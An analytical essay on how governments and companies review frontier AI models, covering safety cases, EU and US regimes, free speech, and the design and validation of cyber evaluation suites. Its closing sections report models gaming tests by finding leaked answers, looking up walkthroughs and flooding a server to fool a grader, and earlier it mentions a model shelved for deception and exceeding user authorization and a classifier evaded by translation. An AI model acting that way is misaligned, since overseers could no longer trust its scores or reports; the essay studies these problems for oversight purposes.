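*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed account by 卜 in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, describes several good features of the procedure. The training team documents how it is training the model to behave and how it confines and monitors the model. A colleague then looks for flaws in the case, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent report, to which the team must respond. The senior leaders who review the case, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, training stops automatically. Auditors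 get enough access to check whether the case is valid.

By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. It said a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. The bodies it names as reviewing or overseeing these decisions belong to OpenAI or its foundation. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure the September guidelines would be enough but thought carrying them out fully would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it was.

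Everyone with a veto works for the developer. OpenAI does sometimes decide against its commercial interest, as it did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorized. But customers and governments have only OpenAI's word that it applies the same standard each time.

An employee who challenges a safety case also depends on the company for a job. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety cases program, and she and Tomek Korbak had helped write the cyber template while at UK AISI. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, OpenAI accuses the three of passing sensitive information to others, including an outside review group, without following the proper procedures,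 and denies that it fires people for raising concerns. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni reply that they acted within their jobs and the company's norms, and that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They urge OpenAI to keep its promise to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to what employees have. An OpenAI research manager wrote that he fully agreed with their recommendations.

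Around the end of November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that every company should have to show it has adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. They left open who would enforce this and what role governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

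### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union already requires developers to explain themselves to a government. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the two American bills. According to CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, these providers must evaluate their models, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

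The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. CSET expects signatories to have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

Under the Code, the developer writes its own pass criteria. It must consider at least four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each, it must define measurable risk tiers based at least partly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developer then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leaves a safety margin. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

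The developer also sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe how the company decided to go ahead, and identify foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It is effectively a safety case, though it is not called one, and those conditions are its defeaters.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, the report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives a slightly stricter deadline, before the model goes on the market. A developer may send the full report up to 15 business days later if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and has received an interim report with the reasons for going ahead. The Code sets no waiting period, so a developer could submit its report and launch the model on the same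 day.

Developers don't need the AI Office's approval to release a model. But since August 2, 2026, the Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. If the report is unconvincing, the Office can demand more information, and if that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Office can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers will mostly apply to models that customers are already using, as the Commerce Department's powers did in June.

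A developer that chooses its own criteria is still accountable to the AI Office by Bovens's definition, because it must justify its conduct to an official body that can question it and impose consequences. That last power is an advance on CAISI's agreements.

The weak point is the standard, because each company sets its own. Suppose one company's limit for cyber risk is a model that can help a novice, and another's is a model that can take over a well-defended network without human help. The same model might be unacceptable at the first company and acceptable at the second, and each could truthfully tell the Office that it had followed its own rule. Companies can also revise their rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the EU's requirements as well as California's, says that the company will update it as its processes and the regulations change.

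The AI Office can reject what a company writes. Developers have to justify their tiers, and *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) says that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art". The Office could tell the second company that its limit was too high when a competitor managed with a lower one. But it would then be applying its own standard, and the next developer would have to guess that standard unless the Office published it. The Code requires much less explanation from the Office than from developers, especially when the Office reads a report and takes no action.

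### Nimrod and confirmation bias

On September 2, 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe, according to *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013). Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found that the Nimrod fleet's safety case had missed the danger.

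In his 2009 report, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. He also criticized the independent adviser, which had endorsed the case without reading the contractor's reports.

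MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says the Haddon-Cave inquiry cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. The passages Aerossurance quotes are less critical of the method. Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss. He blamed the people who prepared the case badly, but still thought safety cases were worth doing. This is only partly reassuring for AI, because a developer in a hurry to launch has an obvious reason to prepare its case badly.

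Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises the deeper objection that anyone who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. This confirmation bias affects honest and competent people too. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that an unbiased case is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

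The reviewer may develop the same bias. In a discussion on the System Safety Mailing List, *NYTimes* (2014), Andrew Rae said Leveson worried that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, asked why, if so, the engineers who check civil aircraft designs on the American regulator's behalf didn't suffer badly from it. That was a fair question in 2014, but it is harder for defenders of safety cases to raise after the 737 MAX crashes.

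Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases because the criticisms rest on false premises, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. But they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. It is also unclear how well safety cases work, as Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that found little evidence of their effectiveness as a tool for regulators. Habli and colleagues rightly point out that one could ask the same question about any safety activity, but a government choosing a method for AI would still want to know whether safety cases work.

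Defenders of safety cases have three main replies. The first is to pay someone to attack the case. Clymer and colleagues want outside experts to write a "risk case" arguing that the model is dangerous, and the reviewer to read both cases before deciding. OpenAI's dissent report applies the same idea inside the company, but an outside critic doesn't have to share the developer's assumptions or worry about being promoted there. Finding flaws in a safety case may still take as much expertise as writing one, and few governments have that expertise. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators fund teams of critics so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

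A reviewer can also require the developer to submit evidence against its own safety case, and could refuse any case that doesn't list failed tests, unexplained results and known defeaters. For the water utility, the developer would have to disclose that it had tried 60 exercises and dropped 20, and explain why it dropped them. A biased developer will still miss some of this evidence, but it would have to lie to leave out anything it had noticed, and the reviewer could check its logs.

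A reviewer can publish the standards by which it will judge safety cases. Britain's nuclear regulator does this in its Safety Assessment Principles, which Clymer and colleagues offer as a model. One target is that accidents at a site should expose no one outside it to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, with 1 in a million as the level to aim for. An operator can design its plant and its safety case to meet those figures, and a court or parliamentary committee can ask whether the regulator applied them.

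Nuclear engineers can estimate such risks from decades of data on pumps, valves and pipes. Nobody has comparable data for AI models, so a published standard for AI would have to be less precise, at least at first. It could still specify which attackers a cyber case must cover, who may choose the exercises and how confident the reviewer has to be. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. That body might write such a standard, in which case the companies whose models are under review would have helped decide what counts as a convincing argument.

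## The case for government testing without power to block release

Even a well-made safety case leaves the final judgement to a reviewer, and some people don't want that reviewer to be a government official with a veto. They think the government should test models, tell developers and likely targets what it finds, and prosecute people who use models to commit crimes, but leave release decisions to developers.

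Government testing without power to block release is close to the official American position. House Republicans wrote in a policy brief that Executive Order 14409 would give the government an "early look" at powerful models without mandatory licensing. The order also directs the Justice Department to prioritise prosecutions of AI-assisted cybercrime under existing laws on hacking and fraud. In late September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

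### Why leave the decision to developers

AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* A flawed measurement does less harm when the government only publishes it than when it uses it to block a release. Suppose a government laboratory finds that a model takes control of 12% of the simulated networks in a test. The laboratory can publish the figure, warn that nobody was defending the networks, and correct the result the next month if the setup turns out to be faulty. If an official used the same figure to block a release, the agency would have to defend it in court, where admitting a flaw could lose the case, so it would have a reason to stop looking for flaws in its tests.

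But immature tests are as bad at showing that a model is safe as they are at showing that it is dangerous. If nobody can tell which it is, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof, and American drug law puts it on the company. People who would put it on the government need some reason to think that wrongly delaying a model does more harm than wrongly releasing it.

Delaying a model's release can weaken cybersecurity, because a model that can help a criminal break into a hospital can also help the hospital find the flaw first. An earlier draft of Trump's executive order would have allowed 90 days of government access before release to other partners. Trump postponed signing it after industry pushback, and the final version allows 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

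This argument works against a review that withholds a model from everyone, but it is much weaker against one that gives defenders access first, because a hospital gains little from a public release that gives its attackers the same model on the same day. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, wants defenders to have a head start and thinks a well-designed approval system for the largest models may already be necessary. Ordinary customers would still lose out by having to wait.

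Officials might also use a veto to reward friends and punish critics. Londono (2026) warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. Before the June order, Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to an earlier Mythos model through Project Glasswing. The White House refused and Anthropic complied, although thezvi doubted that officials had any legal authority to block the expansion. The European Union had been pressing for its own key firms to get access, and outsiders could not tell whether the refusal was prompted by security concerns or by the European request.

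Neil Chilson, whom thezvi cites, objected that arbitrary, informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour companies with connections. This is a good objection to what the White House did, but it supports published rules at least as well as it supports leaving developers alone, because officials stopped the expansion without formal power to block releases.

### Prior approval and free speech

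The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which block speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. If releasing a model is a form of speech, a law that requires official approval before release looks like a prior restraint.

The best-known precedent is about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required the State Department's permission to share it, and according to Lawfare, a legal website, the department refused permission for both the source code and his academic paper about it. He sued, and a federal district court ruled that both were speech. An appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and regulators then loosened the rules. The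 dispute never produced a final appellate ruling, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*.

Unlike Snuffle, a frontier model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. People write the code that trains the model, but they can't read the weights as they read source code. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms but not the weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear but would still build speech protections into any licensing scheme.

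A stronger argument against requiring government approval is that blocking a release also blocks everything the model would have written for its users. According to AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs*, many chatbot outputs easily qualify as protected speech, because the Supreme Court protects works that communicate ideas in any medium. The argument also relies on *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, in which a federal appeals court held that computer code can be speech. Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He puts AI outputs in less protected categories, which would give lawmakers "significant, but not limitless" discretion over safety rules.

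The best answer to the constitutional objection is that a legislature can regulate what software does, even if software is speech. This answer holds whether or not Salib is right. The court in *Corley* accepted that code was speech and still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. A rule against releasing models that can take over company networks also targets a function.

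*Corley* concerned a court order, though, and an approval scheme would let an agency stop a release before any judge had looked at it. Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, expect courts to accept such a scheme as an "administrative prior restraint" because it would have procedural safeguards. The Supreme Court described the classic safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor had to act quickly, go to court to block a film, and prove its case there. An AI regulator could follow similar rules, but it would need tests good enough to persuade a judge.

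This answer works better for hacking than for some other dangers. A reviewer who failed a model for being politically persuasive would be judging its speech, which raises a First Amendment problem. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, sees a similar problem in regulating the contents of the documents that set out a model's values.

The free-speech objection is also strongest against a review that can block release under secret or vague criteria. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), a case about a permit for a protest march, the Supreme Court held that licensing speech requires "narrow, objective, and definite standards". If releasing a model is speech, Congress would have a constitutional reason to state the criteria a model must meet to pass.

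### What a developer is checked against

Even if the government cannot block a model's release, officials and courts can hold the developer to some standard, though under recent state laws the developer mostly writes that standard itself.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not set any test result that would block a model's release.

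If a company promises in its framework not to release any model that takes over more than 10% of its test networks, it breaks the law by releasing one that takes over 12% of them. A competitor that promises only to "take cyber risk into account" can legally release the same model, so companies have a reason to promise as little as they can.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 led by Scott Singer, leaves open how detailed these frameworks should be. Singer and his colleagues argue that legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. They defend SB 53 as a way to avoid both problems, since it lets companies design their own precautions while California collects evidence for better rules later. One person who worked on the report has since joined Anthropic and another has joined OpenAI, but they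 also write that SB 53 should not be the last word.

The Carnegie report describes SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim. A year earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offers no systematic way to do so, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie report partly accepts this criticism, since it calls for California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

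California had earlier considered a tougher bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Lawfare, it would have required outside audits and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. A legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called its successor, SB 53, "very light-touch". Legislators also dropped a provision that would have let the attorney general update SB 53's definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A state department can now only recommend changes to them.

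New York came closer to setting its own standard. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with duties close to California's. When the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, New York will check developers mainly against their own published frameworks, though it will also have a new office to oversee them.

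Singer and his colleagues describe New York's and Illinois's frameworks as similar to California's and inspired by it. If the similarity extends to the standard in Illinois's SB 315, officials there will also check whether a developer kept its promises, which would not tell them whether the promises were good enough.

Incident reports can expose dangers that nobody thought to test for. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* criticises relying on a single laboratory test before release, and quotes CAISI's own view that monitoring after release is crucial. But a state that receives 30 reports about a model still has to decide whether 30 is too many. The Carnegie report treats even how to sort incidents as something California has yet to settle.

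Courts apply a standard that developers don't write. In a negligence case, that standard is reasonable care. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* cites a tracker with nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. In one, a Florida pastor blames a pulmonary embolism on ChatGPT's medical advice.

Lawsuits may push developers to prevent harms like that one. They are a poor substitute for review when a model could enable a $100 billion cyberattack, because the developer might be unable to pay and would blame the attackers. Liability also raises a free-speech problem. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to readers who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on its mushroom encyclopedia, partly because such lawsuits could inhibit authors.

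### The White House Accord

The voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on September 29 adds outside auditors. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the four layers of oversight the companies promised. Each company will have controls on its models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and no federal agency supervises it.

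The White House announced these milestones after its meeting with the companies on December 3, according to CNA:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for implementing controls that monitor models' alignment and unexpected access to other systems |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

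The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards have to exist.

The standards the auditors will use are only partly known. Under the Accord, they assess whether a company's controls work as intended, but the company decides what the controls are meant to do. Suppose a developer builds a classifier to block 50 known hacking prompts. An auditor could truthfully report that it blocks all 50, even if an attacker can get past it by translating the prompts into Welsh. The Accord doesn't prescribe a testing method, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves.

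Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm, Schellman, sells AI audits and would benefit from the accreditation she recommends, but she is right about the gap. An auditor could, for example, judge controls it helped to design.

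The supply of evaluators is another problem. The best-known ones, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, are small and mostly nonprofits. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, nobody has settled who will pay them, how much access they will get or whom they will report to. The Accord doesn't require anyone to publish the evaluators' findings.

The standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning could give auditors a common standard. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is private, but most American brokerage firms have to join it, and it can fine or expel them. It would be hard to describe an AI body with similar powers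 as having no power to block releases.

### When the developer disagrees

Suppose the NSA's testers find that a new model takes control of 30% of their simulated networks. The developer replies that the networks were unrealistically easy and that it will release the model on Friday. This dispute is the hardest case for voluntary review, and neither the executive order nor the Accord resolves it.

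The Accord requires the board committee to ensure that the company fixes the problems its auditors identify, but it doesn't specify what the committee must do about a serious finding, or what happens if the committee sides with management. Desai considers a similar dispute, in which a developer contests an evaluator's report of a serious vulnerability. In her account, the evaluator stands by the evidence, and the developer then decides whether to test further, correct the problem or restrict the release.

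Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, noticed this gap in June. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien, reports that one of them, Theo Bearman, wanted the government's framework to set clear expectations for how companies act on findings before they pass a model on. Press accounts of the framework mention no such expectations, but it is unpublished and may include them.

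Supporters of voluntary review could reply that publicity can achieve much of what a veto would. The government would publish its 30% result together with the developer's objection, and customers and insurers would decide whom to believe. A developer that released the model anyway would struggle to convince a jury that it hadn't known about the danger.

Testing without the power to block release might work reasonably well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can withdraw it if the government's warning proves right. It would not work for a model that anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies. It also depends on the government publishing what it finds, which the American testing center has stopped doing.

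If the finding stays secret, officials can let the launch go ahead and quietly warn likely targets. To stop the launch, they have to pressure the developer in private or use a power meant for something else, as the Commerce Department did when it applied export controls to Fable 5.

### Pressure and gaps

Critics say private pressure has already made voluntary review compulsory in practice. During the preview of GPT-5.6, the government approved access "customer by customer", according to a Guardian report cited by SAN. Commerce Secretary Lutnick personally pressed Sam Altman to get sign-off from other agencies before even the limited rollout. Conner calls the administration's framework a "de facto" licensing system. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but the critics' concern is the consequences it might have faced for refusing so soon after the Fable 5 suspension.

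Informal pressure may not avoid the free-speech problem either. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it objected to and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A distributor stopped selling the listed books, and the Supreme Court held that the commission's conduct was an unconstitutional prior restraint. A developer could make a similar argument about a call from the White House, but it might be reluctant to sue an administration that also decides on its export licences.

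The Congressional Research Service warned that voluntary review can also miss the models that matter most. It identified overly narrow criteria as one gap, which may already exist because the framework reportedly excludes open models and the order's benchmark covers only hacking. Joe O'Brien, who co-wrote the institute's response, adds that companies often use their most capable models internally long before release, and never release some of them. He wants the NSA to consider models in internal use too.

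The review may also be too short. According to Bearman, outside evaluators have had trouble reaching firm conclusions in the time developers allow them, so he wants agencies to use the full 30 days. That would help only with models that developers agree to hand over. The Congressional Research Service notes that participation may expose a company to probing questions about its model's design, training data and test results, and that federal systems holding those details could attract attackers. A developer with an alarming test result has the most to lose from those questions, and under a voluntary scheme it can decline to answer them.

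## How an evaluation suite is specified and validated

All four approaches to review depend on results from an evaluation suite, a set of tests with instructions for running and scoring them. The suite needs construct validity, meaning it must measure the property its builders say it measures. Even careful engineers can build a suite that doesn't. For example, hacking exercises based on old software flaws may measure how many published write-ups of those flaws were in a model's training data.

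The Last Ones, a cyber range built by UK AISI, is a good worked example because the institute has published a lot about it. A cyber range is a simulated network that a model attacks from beginning to end. Range builders want something closer to a real system than a capture-the-flag exercise. According to the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the model may have to backtrack, or use a flaw found in one part of the network to attack another.

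### Eight decisions

A suite's designers start with the threat scenario: the attacker, the target and the attacker's starting point. In the cyber range The Last Ones, the attacker already has access to the network of a small, weakly defended company. The network has no one monitoring it and no defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, UK AISI therefore declines to say whether a model that solves the range could attack a well-defended system.

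They then define the capability. The same post describes the exercise as going from reconnaissance to full takeover of the network, but *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the objective as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. In a real company, a thief might copy a database without controlling much else on the network. If a pass criterion mentioned "takeover", the reviewer would have to decide whether the theft alone met it.

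The tasks in The Last Ones, a UK AISI range, form a chain of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, on about 20 machines. If a model gets stuck on one step, testers can't see whether it could have done the later ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, another UK AISI range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The model had got stuck in the ordinary office systems, and UK AISI warned that the failure didn't necessarily show weakness against industrial ones. Testers could avoid this problem by starting some attempts halfway along the chain.

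A specification also has to name the exact version of the model. In April, Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of the same model solved it in 6 of 10 attempts and solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A government that cleared "Mythos Preview" on the April result would have cleared a model the developer had already improved. The specification should also state whether the model's safeguards are on during testing.

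UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and it expects that Mythos Preview would have done better with more. On its suite of narrower hacking tasks, it allows only 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without this cap, the newest models succeed so often that UK AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can manage. The cap is reasonable for tracking a trend but much less so for deciding whether to release a model, because criminals have no reason to limit themselves to 2.5 million tokens.

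The scoring rule can change which model looks dangerous. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average in April and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, completed 16. On that measure the two are fairly close. But Mythos Preview finished the attack three times and Opus 4.6 never did. The number of tries matters as well. If a model succeeds in 30% of independent attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in five is

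1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

and an attacker who can retry cheaply will care more about the 83%. A company that wants to rely on a model at work has the opposite concern. Researchers at Princeton made that case to NIST in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), drawing on their studies of how reliable AI agents are.

A human baseline helps reviewers interpret a score. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones. Even for the narrower tasks, it timed people on only a little over a third and estimated the rest. The baseline also describes experts, so it doesn't show how far an ordinary criminal would get without the model, which a reviewer needs to know to judge how much the model adds.

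The last decision is when to retire the suite. UK AISI wrote in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they would not distinguish the best models, but its posts on The Last Ones give no rule for retiring that range. It built harder ranges instead. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build, and the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1 the institute reported that two had. At five months each, one team would need more than eight years to build the 20 networks in the invented pass criterion.

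When to retire a suite depends on what it is for. A cyber range that every leading model solves is useless for ranking them, but it can still help to show that a smaller model falls below a limit. Evaluators should retire it when its solution leaks, or when real companies' defences have changed so much that the range no longer resembles them.

### NIST's guidance

NIST published AI 800-2, its draft guidance on benchmarks, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has sections on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Following it is voluntary. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on the draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). This network of government evaluators has ten members, including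 the United States and the United Kingdom.

| Element | The Last Ones | The network's advice, building on NIST's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | An attacker already inside a small, weakly defended company | State the purpose first; use threat models if the test measures the danger only indirectly |
| Capability | A long attack ending in takeover of the network | Define it precisely, list what is left out, and measure its parts separately |
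| Tasks | 32 steps on about 20 machines | Read the items; check their difficulty, variety and number |
| Version and safeguards | Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, reported separately | Record the version and provider, and justify having safeguards on or off |
| Elicitation budget | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt | Tune prompts and settings on separate items from those in the final score |
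| Scoring | Average steps, and complete attacks | Fit the metric to the purpose; check automated graders against people |
| Human baseline | 20 hours, estimated | Useful for comparisons, if statistically sound |
| Retirement | No stated rule; harder ranges followed | Check whether top scores still separate the models |

The advice on tuning would be the hardest for a range builder to follow. Testers improve their prompts and tools by trying them out, and if they do this on the same items they later report, the score will overstate the model's ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final score, which is impossible with a single range. With 20 simulated networks, that leaves four to six, so the reviewer would be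 judging the model on 40 to 60 attempts instead of 200.

The network's document also excludes three subjects that a reviewer would need to assess hacking ability: how to build a new evaluation, how to test agents on long tasks, and how to interpret the results. For agents, it refers readers to NIST's draft and several other guides. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective. In August it published another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which sets out a four-stage method for designing a custom assessment. But the framework is meant for all kinds of AI systems and for whatever goals the organisation using it has.

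### Faulty items

A good specification can still produce a bad suite, so someone has to check the suite once it is built. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Many were meant to measure qualities that researchers define differently, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Validation can show whether a test does what its builders intended, but it can't settle how those qualities should be defined.

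The most basic check is for a qualified person to read the items and the answer key. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs that a model has to repair, and in February 2026 it said the set was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so even a perfect programmer might have scored only 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise scores, though not necessarily by the same amount. It has since audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of the same kind, and found faults there too.

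Even mathematics benchmarks can contain many errors, though they should be easier to check because a proof is right or wrong. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. By then the benchmark had been one of the best-known measures of mathematical ability for more than a year. Its hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50 when the tier launched.

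A test that rejects correct answers is ordinarily unfair to the developer, but in a review that a model passes by scoring low, the same error can cause a false pass. If 16% of hacking exercises wrongly recorded successful attacks as failures, a model with a true success rate of 11% could score about 9% and pass a review with a 10% limit.

A misconfigured router made Zero Energy easier than intended by letting the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). UK AISI disclosed the mistake along with the result. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will have two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside. Until then, the result shows what the models can do once they are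 partly inside the network, which is still alarming but is a different threat scenario from the intended one.

Statistics can help auditors decide which test items to check. In AI 800-3, NIST used data from 22 models to show how evaluators can estimate each item's difficulty. If strong models fail an item that weak ones solve, the item is worth rereading.

### Leaks and shortcuts

Keeping the questions secret reduces the risk that a model has learned the answers in training, but a model can still find answers during the test. NIST calls this solution contamination. CAISI searched its own logs and found that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 had sometimes solved hacking exercises by looking up walkthroughs online. In another case, agents found an answer that the testers had accidentally left in a configuration file. According to NIST, Scale AI found that models' scores fell by about 15% when it blocked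 access to a site that hosted many of the benchmarks.

Models can also exploit the scoring. In CVE-Bench, a model is supposed to attack a server through a specified software flaw, and an automated grader checks whether the attack has had a certain effect, such as making the server stop responding. NIST describes a model that instead flooded the server with data until it went down, which the grader recorded as a success. Whether this is cheating depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. The result doesn't show that the model can exploit the flaw, but it does show that the model can take down a server, and a hospital would suffer much the same harm from either method.

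NIST reported that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, though models attempted it much more often. UK AISI later found that every model it tested had tried to break the rules of its hacking exercises. CyberScoop lists three models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. The evidence conflicts on whether the problem will grow. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic found that more capable models generally cheated more, while UK AISI saw no clear link with capability and attributed the differences largely to training, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The two studies used different tasks, so both findings could be right.

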